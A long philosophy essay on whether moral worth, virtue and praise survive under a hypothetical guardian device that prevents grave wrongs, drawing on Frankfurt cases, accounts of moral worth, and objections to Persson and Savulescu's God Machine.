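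Vihvelin considers the reverse case, in which Black knows nothing about the future and acts on hunches that, by incredible luck, are always right. It would be strange to conclude from his perfect record that Jones could not have chosen differently. She suspects that readers of Frankfurt's story think of Black as a lucky guesser when they judge that Jones is responsible, and as someone who knows what Jones will do when they judge that Jones had no alternative. If so, counting a guardian's errors would not tell us what people under it are able to do unless we also knew why its correct predictions were correct.

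The other views can ignore the misses. For Frankfurt's defenders, it matters only whether the guardian stepped in on this occasion. Defenders of the flicker can say that a miss gives Oskar a larger alternative, which may affect what he earns credit for but not how much. Wolf asks only whether he could do the right thing for the right reasons, and a gap in the guardian's coverage doesn't add to that ability. Sparrow would think the gap changes little, because a slave is still a slave even if his master is inattentive one afternoon in a hundred.

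Mistaken interventions matter on almost any view, because they deprive people of praise they were about to earn. This is a familiar kind of bad luck, like that of a boy whose sister tells on him just as he is about to admit he broke a window.

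## Whether moral worth and virtue depend on what the person would have done

In 1785 Kant distinguished doing the right thing from deserving moral credit for it, using the example of a shopkeeper who charges all his customers a fair price because a reputation for honesty is good for trade. The shopkeeper would have cheated if cheating had paid better, so his customers are lucky to be treated fairly. Nearly everyone who writes about moral worth agrees that an act has none if the person did right only by luck.

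They disagree about what kind of luck matters. If the shopkeeper's honesty lacks moral worth because he would have cheated had it paid, then moral worth depends on how people would behave in other circumstances. An idle guardian might then matter after all, because it changes what would happen in those circumstances even though it does nothing in the actual ones.

Arpaly (2002), in *Moral Worth*, thinks the shopkeeper lacks credit because of his motive, not his unreliability. Even in a world where an invisible hand made the profit motive reliably lead to right acts, he would earn no credit for his fair prices, because what attracts him to them has nothing to do with what makes them right. She compares him to someone who reads *Lolita* for the scandal and so happens to read a great novel.

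A guardian is an invisible hand of this kind, since it would reliably keep people from murdering anyone whatever their motives, including greed and boredom. If Arpaly is right about the shopkeeper, a guardian cannot give moral worth to anyone's restraint, but it is less obvious that a guardian cannot take moral worth away.

### Acting on the right reasons

Arpaly holds that people deserve praise for doing right if they did it in response to the features that make it right. Similarly, Julia Markovits holds that an act has moral worth if and only if the reasons that moved the person are the reasons why the act was right. Neither requires the person to know that the act is right. Huckleberry Finn believes that helping Jim escape from slavery is stealing, but he does it anyway because he has come to see Jim as a person like himself. Both philosophers think Huck deserves praise.

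A sincere wish to do right is not enough to earn moral credit. Arpaly imagines an extremist, Ron, who thinks that killing people is not generally wrong but that killing a fellow Jew is. He very much wants to kill Tamara but refrains because she is Jewish. Ron wants to do the right thing and does it, but he earns no credit, because her being Jewish is not what makes killing her wrong.

Ron and Oskar both want someone dead and both hold back. But Oskar holds back because of what the death would do to his rival and his rival's family, which really is a reason not to kill him. On this kind of account, only his reason for holding back matters to whether his restraint has moral worth. So if Emil's restraint has moral worth, Oskar's does too.

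How much credit Oskar deserves is a separate question. Arpaly holds that people deserve more praise the stronger the moral concern that led them to act. Someone who keeps helping others through a severe depression deserves more than someone who helps only when life is going well. But if a misanthrope has to force himself to help even at the best of times, his struggle may show only that his concern is half-hearted. So Oskar's struggle counts in his favour if losing his job nearly overwhelmed a strong concern for other people, but not if he came close to murder because he has never cared much about other people's lives.

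### Asking for more than the right reasons

Some philosophers want a tighter connection between a person's motives and right conduct. Paulina Sliwa's example is Jean, who drives a friend to an important meeting to spare her a great embarrassment. Sliwa asks what Jean would have done if the only way to spare her friend had been to kill the friend's ex-boyfriend. If Jean was moved only by the wish to prevent embarrassment, Sliwa thinks she did right by a fluke. *Moral Worth and Moral Knowledge* therefore argues that an act has moral worth only if the person is moved by a concern for doing what is right, together with the knowledge that the act is right. People who know that an act is right could not easily have been mistaken about it, so their motives would also guide them correctly in similar situations.

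If Jean lived under a guardian, her wish to spare her friend could not end in murder, whatever the circumstances. If moral worth depended simply on whether she would have ended up killing someone, switching on the guardian would increase the moral worth of giving her friend a lift across town, which is absurd. Sliwa does not have to accept this result, because her requirement concerns what Jean knows and cares about.

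Isserow (2019), in *Moral Worth and Doing the Right Thing by Accident*, argues that requiring knowledge for moral worth is too demanding. She describes a man who sees a child drowning and is unsure whether a rescue would violate duties he has to himself. He is slightly more confident, with good reason, that he ought to save her, and he jumps in. He doesn't know that he is doing right, so on Sliwa's account his rescue has no moral worth. Isserow wants moral worth to be within reach of children, who have little moral insight, and of people who are trying to recover from a bad past.

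*Moral Worth in Gettier Cases* offers a different kind of counterexample. In a Gettier case, someone has a justified true belief that falls short of knowledge because of luck. Here, two people text a rabbi with moral questions. The rabbi answers the first person, but the second gets a reply from a thief who has stolen the rabbi's phone and happens to give the same answer the rabbi would have given. Only the first person gains moral knowledge, but it is hard to believe that their acts differ in moral worth.

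Instead of knowledge, Isserow requires that the person care about the act's rightness, or about what makes it right, for its own sake. The person must also bring the act about competently, which requires justified beliefs about it. This rules out Cara, who wants to do her duty but has no idea whether it includes giving to famine relief, and so flips a coin to decide. Neither requirement depends on what the person would have done on another occasion.

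Isserow admits that what a person would have done in other circumstances can reveal their motive. Suppose a woman dives into dangerous rapids to save her poodle. If she would have stayed on the bank without an audience, she probably wanted applause. But if she would have stayed on the bank for a Great Dane, she is no less praiseworthy for saving the poodle. Isserow concludes that what she would have done without an audience matters only as evidence of her actual motive. Frankfurt judged Jones in much the same way, by his actual reasons for acting.

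Fearnley (2022) defends the opposite view in *Moral worth, right reasons and counterfactual motives*. She holds that people deserve praise only if they would also have done the right thing, for the right reasons, in a range of normal circumstances. The wider the range, the more praise they deserve. In her example, Kirke and Lola each give a £500 work bonus to UNICEF, Kirke after pacing for hours and Lola without hesitating. To put artificial numbers on their motives, Kirke's desire to help has a strength of 50 and his desire to keep the money 49, while Lola's desire to help has a strength of 40 and nothing opposes it. If credit depended on the strength of the good desire that produced the act, Kirke would deserve more, which Fearnley thinks is a mistake. She thinks he deserves very little if being hungry or forgetting his banking password would have stopped him.

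On Fearnley's view, people can deserve credit for an act even if they would have failed to do it in unusual circumstances. A woman who runs a marathon for charity doesn't lose credit just because she would have dropped out if she had broken her ankle, since people don't normally break an ankle at the starting line. But if Oskar gave up the poisoning by a margin as narrow as Kirke's, and would have gone ahead after a poor night's sleep, his restraint may have no moral worth on this view. The same is true of Emil, so this has nothing to do with the guardian.

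Sparrow argues for a weaker requirement, that acting for the right reasons involves responding properly to changes in the circumstances. When we praise someone for helping a person in need, we assume that the helper would not have felt the same pull if there had been no need. Sparrow uses this point to object to drugs that are supposed to make people more moral, because such a drug may make people loving or brave whether or not the object of their love or the cause they serve deserves it. Oskar meets the requirement as long as his pity responds to the harm the poison would do.

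### Which "would have" matters

"What Oskar would have done after a poor night's sleep" can mean either what his own motives would have led him to do or what would have happened with the guardian there. His motives might have led him to decide on murder, but the guardian would then have stopped him.

Anyone who thinks moral worth depends on other circumstances has to be asking about the person's motives. Otherwise, Jean's lift would gain moral worth overnight. Fearnley's account needs care here because she counts a circumstance as normal partly because it is common, and a guardian that covers everyone for life would be common. In every normal circumstance, then, nobody commits murder, and if the guardian works by making people feel a suitable revulsion, they even seem to refrain for the right reasons. Read this way, the account makes everybody's restraint perfectly robust.

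Fearnley can avoid this problem because she says that other circumstances matter only as a measure of how strong a person's motive is. If the guardian would have supplied the revulsion, the case does not measure the person's own motive, so she can ignore it. Levy's objection to leaving an intervener out of the story is less of a threat here, because it concerned Jones's *capacities* rather than the strength of a motive such as Oskar's pity. We find out how strong that pity is by considering what Oskar would do without the guardian.

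### Two people who keep the same promise

Walter is diabetic and housebound, and snow has closed the road to his house. Ines has promised to bring him insulin on Saturday, and Tomas has promised to do it on Sunday. Without it he could die. Each walks up the hill with the insulin because Walter needs it. The weather is fine on both days, and nothing tempts either of them to stay home.

Ines would have kept her promise whatever she had to give up. Tomas would have broken his if someone had offered him fifty pounds to do a job with his van instead, but nobody did. The guardian treats leaving Walter to die as a serious wrong, so it would have made either of them go, but it did not intervene on either day.

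On Markovits's account, both acts have moral worth, because both people acted on the reason that made the walk right. Isserow would have to agree if Tomas cares about Walter for Walter's own sake. A critic may doubt that he does, since Tomas would have left Walter for fifty pounds. Isserow treats the missing audience as evidence that the woman in the rapids wanted applause. But vanity would explain why that woman dived in, whereas money can't explain why Tomas climbed the hill, because nobody paid him. His willingness to leave for fifty pounds is evidence that his concern is weak, but not that he went for some other reason.

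For Arpaly, the weakness of Tomas's concern affects how much credit he deserves. One of her examples is a woman who gives to charity because the phone rings on a Sunday morning and her credit card is near the bed. The woman acts for moral reasons but shouldn't expect much praise, and Tomas is in much the same position. Arpaly's later work with Timothy Schroeder, as Fearnley reports it, might imply that Tomas and Ines deserve more equal credit. Arpaly and Schroeder compare a moral saint with a person of average good will, each of whom gives directions to a lost motorist. They think both deserve the same credit because giving directions doesn't require the saint's deeper commitment. A walk in fine weather may not require Ines's either.

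Tomas knows that bringing the insulin is right. Sliwa's account has the surprising result that if this knowledge and a concern for doing right move him, his act has moral worth, just as Ines's does. Knowledge protects people from doing wrong by mistake, but if Tomas had taken the fifty pounds, he would have known that it was wrong.

Only Fearnley's account might leave Tomas with no moral credit. If people often offer him fifty pounds for a morning with the van, he would fail Walter in many normal circumstances and fall below Fearnley's threshold. In a village where nobody ever makes such an offer, he might pass. Ines passes easily, and the account does not require her to be willing to go whatever the sacrifice.

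A post on the Blog of the APA (2025) argues that people basically deserve praise for what they care about and for what they try to do about it. They can also earn "extra credit" when they deliberately bring about something good by acting on what they care about. If Ines had slipped on the ice and never arrived, she would still have deserved praise for caring and trying. Because she did bring Walter the insulin, she can have the extra credit too, even though the guardian would have got the insulin to him anyway.

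These accounts disagree a good deal about Tomas, but removing the guardian would not change any of their verdicts, because the same two people would still climb the same hill for the same reasons. The guardian does make Walter safer, since without it his life on Sunday would have depended on nobody in the village wanting a van.

Perhaps the most natural judgement is that Walter should thank both of them but rely on only one. If he learned about the fifty pounds, he would stop trusting Tomas, but he would have no reason to take back his thanks for Sunday. This fits Isserow's view that the worth of an act is distinct from the goodness of the person.

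### A thermometer and a hidden helper

Philosophers have had a similar argument about knowledge, which also seems to require more than being right by luck. In a well-known case by Duncan Pritchard, a man called Temp checks the temperature of his room on a broken thermometer whose readings wander at random. But a hidden helper controls the heating and, whenever Temp looks at the thermometer, makes the room match the reading. Temp's beliefs about the temperature are always true and could not easily have been false. Still, he does not *know* the temperature, because the helper is fitting it to his beliefs when his beliefs should depend on it, and he is right through no ability of his own.

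Temp is like the shopkeeper whom the invisible hand keeps honest, or someone whom the guardian steers away from murder. In each case, something other than the person produces the success. An idle guardian is more like a helper who is there only in case a working thermometer breaks. With the thermometer working, Temp knows the temperature, and the helper's presence does not undermine his knowledge.

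In a less comfortable version of the case, the thermometer is broken but happens to show the right temperature this morning, so the helper has nothing to do. Temp still doesn't know the temperature, even though nobody has interfered and his belief could not easily have been false. If moral worth works as knowledge does, someone could argue that Tomas's concern is like this thermometer. It happened to point the right way on Sunday, so he deserves no credit for acting on it, just as Temp has no knowledge.

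The rabbi's phone example is a reason to doubt that moral worth is as demanding as knowledge. It is also unfair to compare Tomas to a broken thermometer. A broken thermometer does not respond to the temperature, whereas Tomas went up the hill because Walter was ill and would not have gone if Walter had been well. He is more like a working thermometer that a light knock would break. People often learn the temperature from delicate thermometers, though they may hesitate to trust one in a busy corridor where someone knocks it every few minutes. Fearnley would begin to withhold credit from Tomas at roughly that point.

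### Virtue under a guardian

Tomas clearly lacks virtue, because a disposition that gives way for fifty pounds isn't stable. On every account, what a person would have done matters to whether they are virtuous. Several philosophers, including Markovits, refuse to consider other circumstances when they judge an act. They suspect that their opponents have confused the worth of the act with the virtue of the person.

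Even if virtue depends on what people would do, a guardian that ensures nobody would do anything terrible does not thereby make everyone equally good or make goodness meaningless. Tomas keeps his disposition, as a fragile glass stays fragile when packed in foam, and he is just as easy to bribe with the guardian there as without it.

A guardian with good judgement would stop people from acting on their worst dispositions, but it has no reason to stop the virtuous from acting on theirs. So it would mask Tomas's weakness but never Ines's virtue. Ines can still see that Walter is frightened, worry about him on the way home and go back the next day with soup.

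Pettit, whose account of domination Sparrow borrowed, argues in *The Robust Demands of the Good* that goods such as friendship, honesty and respect require more than treating someone well in the actual circumstances. To be a friend, a person must also be ready to help in a range of other circumstances, including some in which helping would be less convenient. Someone who is kind only while kindness is easy gives the other person the benefits of kindness but not friendship. This is similar to Pettit's point about the kindly master.

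On this view, Tomas and Ines both bring Walter insulin, but only Ines is his friend. The guardian guarantees that he would get the insulin even if the weather were worse or someone made a better offer, but it can't make Tomas his friend. It also doesn't make Ines less of a friend, since her readiness to come through a blizzard is a fact about her. Walter may need such a friend less if something else would keep him alive, but people who could afford a nurse still value a friend who would sit up with them.

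### Whether people could use their virtue

Harris said that virtue requires the freedom to fall, but insisted that he was not talking about the state of anyone's soul. These remarks seem to conflict, since virtue is a state of the soul if anything is. *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* uses Aristotle to reconcile them. People acquire a virtuous character by habit, but Aristotle thought the highest human good was *eudaimonia*, or flourishing, which he defined as a life of activity in accordance with virtue. So people need to use their virtue, as well as have it, to flourish.

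On this reading, Harris objects that people under the God Machine might have virtuous characters but could not live virtuous lives, because the important results would happen whatever they chose. The reading also explains why Harris said that his concern was not praise, because Aristotle thought that people praise virtue but *honour* flourishing, which is too good for praise.

This reading makes Harris consistent, but it relies on his claim about making a difference. The case of the nurse with a reliable colleague suggested that this claim is wrong. If it is, Ines used her virtue on Saturday as fully as anyone could when she noticed what Walter needed, cared about it, and carried the insulin up the hill.

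Pugh himself adds two objections. First, Aristotle thought flourishing also requires things such as friends and wealth, which other people's crimes can take away, so preventing those crimes may protect people's chance to flourish. Second, people who think a good life consists in pleasure, or in getting what one wants, have no reason to accept such a thoroughly moral account of it.

A guardian would remove some occasions for virtue. Nobody would need the courage to hide a family from murderers, or the patience to win over a violent man. That may be a loss to people who would have been at their best then. But illness, snow, loneliness and small dishonesties would still give people many chances to act well. Long periods of peace remove the same occasions, and hardly anyone denies that people in peaceful countries can flourish.

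### Character that forms under a lifelong guardian

If Ines has lived with the guardian since birth, "what she would have done without the guardian" could mean without it on Saturday or without it all her life. Had she grown up among murders, she might have become hard or frightened and let Walter die. But we don't judge an honest man by how he would have turned out if thieves had raised him. To find out how strong Ines's concern is, we should imagine the guardian gone only on Saturday and keep her past the same.

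That past may raise another doubt, because people in the guardian's world might not have shaped their own characters. Philosophers disagree about what makes a desire a person's own, and Pugh sorts their answers into several kinds. In work separate from his story about Jones and Black, Frankfurt thought that a desire is a person's own if the person wants it to be the desire they act on. On this view, an addict who hates his craving does not act on his own will when he gives in to it. Other philosophers add that the desire must have the right history, so a hypnotist cannot make a desire someone's own just by also making the person approve of it.

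Although the guardian could have controlled how Ines's kindness formed, her kindness passes all of these tests if the guardian has never altered her mind. She approves of it, and it grew out of ordinary experiences, such as having an aunt who visited the sick and once letting down a friend.

The harder case is a person whose mind the guardian has altered. Suppose Nadia, at fifteen, was about to hold her stepbrother's head under water. A guardian of design A steered her, and she felt a sudden horror and let go. She remembers that afternoon as the day she learned that she could never hurt anyone. She has been gentle for the forty years since, and she thinks of that moment whenever she loses her temper.

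On Frankfurt's test, Nadia's gentleness is her own, because she wholeheartedly wants to be gentle. David DeGrazia, who defends moral enhancement, would ask whether she would feel alienated from her gentleness if she reflected on where it came from. She might be appalled, or she might be grateful, as a woman may be glad to learn that her grandmother kept her from marrying a swindler by burning his letters. So on this test, two people with identical histories could get different answers, depending on how they would react. Philosophers who think that a desire is inauthentic if it was produced by bypassing the person's reason will say that Nadia's horror was not hers, whether or not she is grateful.

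They need not say the same about the forty years. If character comes from habit, as Aristotle thought, Nadia's comes mostly from the thousands of times she chose to be gentle when she could have been cruel in small ways. The guardian left those choices to her. It supplied the beginning of her character, and people owe that beginning to many things they did not choose.

Still, when a parent pulls a child's hand away from a stone, the child knows that she meant to throw it. She can be ashamed and decide to be different. The guardian left Nadia with a false memory of her goodness, so she never had the chance to be ashamed. A guardian of design C would have held her arms still and left her to think about what she had tried to do. That would have been more frightening, but it would have helped her more in developing her character.

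How often the guardian intervenes also matters. A man it had to steer every week would exercise too little restraint of his own to form a habit of it. However gentle he felt, his apparent self-control would be the guardian's work. He might still be generous and loyal, and those virtues would be his own.

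## What changes when people know about the guardian

Ines and Tomas did not think about the guardian when they took the insulin up the hill. Jones does not know about Black, but people under a guardian probably would know about it, as they do in Savulescu and Persson's story, and this could change what they do. Suppose Oskar gives up his plan to poison his rival because he realizes that the guardian would stop him. The guardian has then changed what he does without ever stepping in.

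Frankfurt ignored Black because removing him from the story would change neither what Jones did nor why. If we remove the guardian from the golf story, the rival may well die. So Frankfurt's argument gives us no reason to credit this Oskar, even though the guardian never interfered with his mind. Persson and Savulescu's reply about the locked room has the same limit.

A guardian that never intervenes can therefore still shape what people think is worth wanting. If Oskar knows about the guardian but gives up the plan for the sake of his rival's family, he has a better claim to credit. He resembles Frankfurt's third Jones, who knew about a threat but acted on a decision he had already made. Oskar keeps his credit if his pity would have been enough to stop him without the thought that he was bound to fail.

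### Whether anyone could still intend a murder

Garry Young (2020), in *Objections to the God Machine Thought Experiment*, doubts that the story makes sense, given established views of how beliefs and desires lead to intentions and intentions to acts. On a common view, people cannot intend what they believe to be impossible. A man can wish that he had been born in Venice, but he can't intend it. Someone who is sure that the machine prevents every murder can want his rival dead but cannot intend to kill him. The God Machine of 2012 intervenes only after an intention forms, so if everybody believed in it, it would never intervene. Yet in the story, people know about the machine and it still changes the intentions of would-be murderers.

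Young thinks any technology that intervenes directly in people's moral conduct has to overcome this objection. It has some force against a guardian of design A or B, but at least three kinds of people could still form the intention:

- **People in a rage.** A man who gave up smoking last week may still reach for the packet in his pocket. Similarly, someone who snatches up a knife may not have the guardian in mind.
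- **People who think they are right.** The guardian stops only serious wrongs. A fanatic who is certain that his victim deserves to die will expect it to let him proceed.
- **People who know that the guardian makes mistakes.** Suppose it misses one attempt in a hundred, purely by chance. Under design C, a man who tried again every day would have a better than even chance of succeeding within ten weeks.

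Widespread belief in the guardian would mostly deter calculating would-be murderers, who would give up before it had to intervene. They earn no credit for this, since they still want to kill and have only realized that they can't.

The objection also raises a problem about the people in the story who take extra courses in moral improvement so that the machine will never have to alter their intentions. If believing in the machine already keeps them from intending murder, the courses can remove only the desire to murder. Young also questions their reasons for enrolling and thinks Savulescu and Persson's idea of "complete freedom" is too demanding. He adds that whether these people could ever achieve it is contested, because the machine still takes away some of their alternatives.

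### Deliberating about a closed option

Philosophers have long disagreed about what people must believe about their options to deliberate. In *An Essay on Free Will* (1983), Peter van Inwagen imagined a man in a room with two doors who believes that one is locked and the other is not, but has no idea which. Van Inwagen thought the man could not deliberate about which door to leave by, though he could deliberate about which to try first. Van Inwagen concluded that people can deliberate only between things they believe they can do.

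Nelkin and Pereboom both rejected this requirement, partly because it suggests that someone who believes in determinism contradicts himself whenever he makes a decision. For Nelkin, roughly, deliberators have to believe that their own deliberation will explain which option they take. Pereboom proposed that deliberators must not already be certain which option they will take, and must believe that if they judged any one of the options best, they would take it on the basis of that judgement. The second condition explains the two-door case without mentioning alternatives. The man fails it because he doesn't believe that judging the left door best would get him through it.

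The three accounts differ on determinism, but all imply that Oskar cannot deliberate about whether to kill his rival if he is certain that the guardian works. He believes that he cannot kill his rival, so he fails van Inwagen's test. He does not believe that his own thinking will settle whether the rival is killed, so he fails Nelkin's. He is certain that he won't kill the rival, and that he wouldn't even if he judged it best, so he fails both of Pereboom's.

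This matters for credit because most defenders of the idle guardian describe Oskar as weighing murder and deciding against it. Guidance control, for example, depends on how his deliberation responds to reasons. If he cannot rationally deliberate about murder, he never makes the decision they want to praise. Frankfurt's Jones avoids this problem because he wrongly thinks that both options are open. A little doubt would solve it for Oskar too. If he thinks the guardian might miss him, he can consider taking the chance and decide against it because of what the murder would do to the family.

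### What is left to refrain from

Refraining from an act seems to require at least the thought that one might do it, so nobody refrains from walking through walls. In *Moral Blindness*, Harris requires more, since he thinks being good means choosing for a reason not to do wrong. People who are certain that they could not murder anyone don't commit murder, but they don't refrain from it in either sense.

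But Oskar can still refrain from other things. Under design C he can stage an attempt, knowing that it will fail. Young points out that a victim who knew about the machine would have no good reason to fear for his life, though he might feel what people feel during a horror film or on a rollercoaster. He would also learn that someone wanted to murder him, which would change their relationship. Young thinks this might be a reason for the machine to step in earlier. It also means that Oskar could hurt his rival badly by putting poison in the tea in front of him, and could deserve credit for deciding not to.

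He can also give up the hatred. If he is sure he will never act on it, he may see no harm in lying awake imagining his rival's funeral. Suppose he nevertheless thinks of the rival's children, pours the poison away and stops going over the old quarrel. He has done something difficult for a good reason, and no guardian would have forced him to do it. He has not refrained from murder, though, because he thought murder was impossible.

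Oskar might also say that he would not kill his rival even if he could. This may be true and to his credit, but it is easy to say when he will never have the chance, just as a man who has never been to sea can easily promise not to join a mutiny. His claim is more credible if he has given up things he could have kept, such as his hatred.

### Relying on the guardian

People who know about a safeguard often rely on it. A climber on a rope tries moves she would never try without one, which is sensible as long as the rope holds. Oskar might likewise drink with his rival while furious, because he knows the guardian will prevent anything terrible. If it then had to steer him away from violence, he would miss some credit that a more careful man would have earned by staying at home.

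A worse habit would be to treat the guardian as a conscience. Someone unsure whether a plan is wrong may go ahead, thinking the guardian would stop him if it were really wrong. This is bad reasoning because the guardian permits petty theft, adultery and a good deal of cruelty, and may miss some of what it is meant to prevent. But it is tempting, especially for people who grew up with the guardian. They would do the right thing in the gravest matters but gradually lose the ability to say why it was right. Sparrow's point about drugs applies to them. Acting for the right reasons means responding properly when circumstances change, and they would be responding to whether the guardian intervened.

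People might also look after one another less. Philosophers of religion have raised this worry about a God who reliably prevented the worst harms, because nobody would have much motive to protect a neighbour whom God would protect anyway. One answer is that God would prevent only part of the harm when people failed to prevent it themselves. Wrongdoers might then still succeed, and kind people would still have harm to prevent. A guardian could follow the same policy, but it would be hard to explain to a woman with a broken jaw that it had allowed the first punch for the sake of other people's moral character.

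It isn't always a fault to stop guarding against what can't happen. Londoners don't watch for wolves, and nobody thinks them careless. The carelessness matters if it spreads to things the guardian permits. Whether it would spread is a psychological question, and we have no evidence from a society that has lived under such a guardian. Persson and Savulescu's point that people could still learn from lesser wrongs gives some reason for hope, since someone who must control their temper to keep their friends will get some practice in self-control.

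### Praise without evidence

Young's second objection is that people under the machine seem unable to give themselves or others warranted praise for abstaining from grossly immoral acts. One reason he gives is that, in a world without the machine, such abstention deserves praise, other things being equal, because the person is aware that they could have done something grossly immoral. People who know about the machine lack this awareness.

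This ground is weaker than it looks, because Young himself argues in *A Response to Coren's Objections to the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* (2017) that being able to do otherwise is sufficient for responsibility but not necessary. He counts awareness of the alternatives as part of being able to do otherwise, and he requires at least one alternative to be the moral inverse of the rest. For people who have no such alternative, he proposes the Twin World Condition. Under this condition, a person is responsible if a twin, in a world that differs only in having alternatives, acts the same way.

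Emil is nearly Oskar's twin. If Emil gives up the poisoning when he could go through with it, then under Young's condition Oskar is responsible for giving it up too. Young also discusses a person whose every option is morally good, as Oskar's might be under a strict guardian, and accepts that this person deserves praise if a twin who could do wrong also does right.

Oskar's knowledge of the guardian complicates the comparison. If the twin shares all Oskar's beliefs, he wrongly believes that a guardian is watching him, and he may give up the plan only because he thinks it hopeless. We then learn nothing about Oskar's pity from the twin's restraint. If the twin knows that nobody is watching, his restraint is some evidence about Oskar's pity, but the two worlds now differ in more than the available alternatives. The second comparison is the useful one, so Young would have to relax his condition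 slightly to make it.

But nobody can observe the twin world, which suggests a better reason for the objection. The God Machine acts unnoticed, so neither an onlooker nor Oskar can be sure whether Oskar gave up the plan himself or the machine made him do it.

### The doubt in numbers

The seriousness of this doubt depends on how many people would choose badly if left to themselves. Suppose 10,000 people are each tempted to commit a grave wrong. The guardian catches 99% of bad choices and steers those people to the right act. It also mistakenly overrides 1% of good choices, causing those people to do the right thing when they would have done it anyway.

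If 1% of 10,000 people would choose badly, there are 100 bad choices and 9,900 good ones. The guardian reverses 99 of the bad choices and misses one. It also overrides 99 of the good choices and leaves 9,801 alone. Of the resulting 9,999 right acts, 9,801, or 98%, are the person's own. The table gives the same calculation for populations in which more people would choose badly.

| Would choose badly | Right acts of their own | Bad choices reversed | Good choices overridden | Wrongs missed | Share of right acts that are the person's own |
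|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,801 | 99 | 99 | 1 | 98% |
| 50% | 4,950 | 4,950 | 50 | 50 | about 50% |
| 90% | 990 | 8,910 | 10 | 90 | about 10% |

In general, if *b* is the proportion who would choose badly, the share of right acts that are people's own is

0.99(1 − *b*) ÷ [(1 − *b*) + 0.99*b*].

With a perfect guardian, this would be 1 − *b*, which gives 99%, 50% and 10%. So how far people can trust one another's restraint depends almost entirely on *b*, and hardly at all on the guardian's mistakes. But the guardian hides *b*. Under a perfect guardian, a population of would-be murderers would have the same crime figures as a population of people who would never commit a crime.

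If the guardian is imperfect, people can estimate how many bad choices are made. If they know that it misses one in a hundred, they can multiply the murders that still happen by a hundred. One murder among the 10,000 suggests about 100 bad choices, and fifty suggest about 5,000. A small number of failures would thus be some of the best evidence that the guardian rarely had to step in.

Savulescu and Persson's story belongs in the first row or above it, since their machine seldom intervenes. People there could praise one another quite confidently if they knew how seldom it does, but nobody knows this.

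Even a figure of 98% may not warrant praising a particular person. A court would not convict a spectator of sneaking into a stadium merely because 98% of the crowd had done so, and Young could say that praise also needs evidence about the individual. Such evidence would often exist. The guardian leaves most conduct alone, so Oskar's friends can see whether he is kind when he could be unkind. Oskar can also consider how his thoughts developed. If he argued with himself for a week and slowly changed his mind, that seems less likely to be the guardian's work than a sudden revulsion at the last moment, though a guardian able to alter beliefs could presumably fake the week of deliberation too.

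The problem is worst for people who came closest to doing wrong. A larger share of them would have gone ahead, so they belong in a lower row of the table than people who were barely tempted. Abstaining is also most clearly an achievement for them, so others would have most reason to doubt the restraint that most deserves praise.

### Deserving credit and being known to deserve it

Each of the 9,801 people still turned back for their own reasons, even though 198 others look just like them. An anonymous donor deserves thanks though nobody knows whom to thank, and she would deserve them just as much if the letter that would have proved who gave the money burned. Young's objection, on this second ground, is about whether people are in a position to give praise, so someone can accept it completely and still hold that the praise is deserved.

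Still, the loss would be real. Being thanked helps people learn that their efforts matter, and their self-respect depends partly on being able to look back at a bad week and think that they came through it themselves. Oskar deserves to think so, but he would always have to add "unless it was the guardian". He and his friends might settle for conditional praise, such as "If that was you, well done." People already say something like this when they are unsure of one another's motives, as with Kant's shopkeeper, who may be honest only because it is good for business. But they can keep watching the shopkeeper until he has a chance to cheat, whereas a guardian that works well never lets anyone see what a person would do if left free in the gravest matters.

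### A guardian that reports

The guardian could remove the doubt by announcing each intervention. In the first population, it would report 198 interventions, and everyone else who did right could be sure that the act was their own. The share of unreported right acts that are people's own would rise from 98% to 100% in the first population and from about 50% to 100% in the second. Oskar could look back on his week and know whether his right acts were his own.

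The people in the reports would suffer for this. In the better population, a guardian that cannot recognise its own mistakes would announce that it stopped 198 people from doing wrong, when 99 of them, or half, were about to do right. In the population where half would choose badly, it would accuse 5,000 people, of whom only 50 would be innocent. Its reports are therefore least reliable where people are best, which is also where the shame of being accused would be greatest. A woman who had just decided to spare her stepfather would be told that she had decided to kill him, and she might believe it because the guardian hardly ever errs.

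The guardian might tell only the person concerned whether it had intervened. Someone like Nadia, whom it steered away from drowning her stepbrother, would then have a chance to feel ashamed. Others would have good reason to praise themselves. But everyone else would have to take their word for it, and those with the most to hide would be the least likely to tell. A public report would be more useful to onlookers but far more destructive, since wives would learn about their husbands and business partners about each other. Young's remark about the victim who finds out that someone wants him dead would apply to every household where the guardian had intervened.

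Public reports would also influence people who never appeared in them. A man might avoid any murderous thought for fear of being named, and his restraint would then be like the honesty of Kant's shopkeeper, who charges fair prices because it is good for business. The reports would make moral credit easier to recognise, but they would also give people a motive for restraint that earns no credit.

A more modest arrangement is to publish only the total number of interventions. If people knew that the guardian had stepped in on 198 of 10,000 occasions, and how often it makes mistakes, they could work out, without anyone being exposed, that about 98% of their neighbours' right acts were their own. Oskar would still not know whether the guardian had stepped in on him, but his friends would have better grounds for giving him the benefit of the doubt.

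### A guardian nobody knows about

Keeping the guardian secret would restore nearly everything that people lose by knowing about it. Oskar would believe that he could kill his rival, so he could intend to do it, deliberate about it and decide against it. He would have no reason to become less careful or to leave moral questions to a machine. If he gave up the plan, he would do so exactly as Emil did, and the guardian would be idle in both senses. On Frankfurt's view, this is the arrangement that clearly preserves his full moral credit.

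Secrecy would also make praise feel warranted again, though people would be wrong slightly more often than they realised. In the first population they would praise 9,999 people for their restraint, 198 of them mistakenly. Young's demand for awareness would only appear to be met, because Oskar would falsely believe that he could do otherwise. This would not satisfy anyone who thinks praise requires an actual alternative, but that is the old dispute about Jones, which secrecy does not change.

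The guardian's existence would be difficult to keep secret. People would notice that murder had stopped, and some of them would investigate. The guardian would have to let them find out or interfere with their beliefs. Investigating is not wrong, so interfering would go far beyond stopping serious wrongs. The guardian could avoid this by allowing enough murders for the murder rate to look natural, but it would then be letting people be killed to protect its secret.

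No one could consent to a secret guardian, dismiss it or complain about it. The elected assembly that Persson and Savulescu suggested could not review a machine it had never heard of, and if its members did know, they would have to deceive the people who elected them. Sparrow's worry about being in another's power would be most serious here, because people can at least resent a master they know about.

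If the guardian is kept secret, a later discovery can also make people doubt credit they have earned. Suppose that Oskar learns of the guardian when he is seventy. He gave up the poisoning by himself at forty, and nothing he learns can change that. But he has spent thirty years believing that he proved his character to himself then, and now he can only estimate how likely it is that the guardian didn't intervene. If the guardian kept records, he could ask to see his own. Some people would want to look immediately, and others would rather not know.
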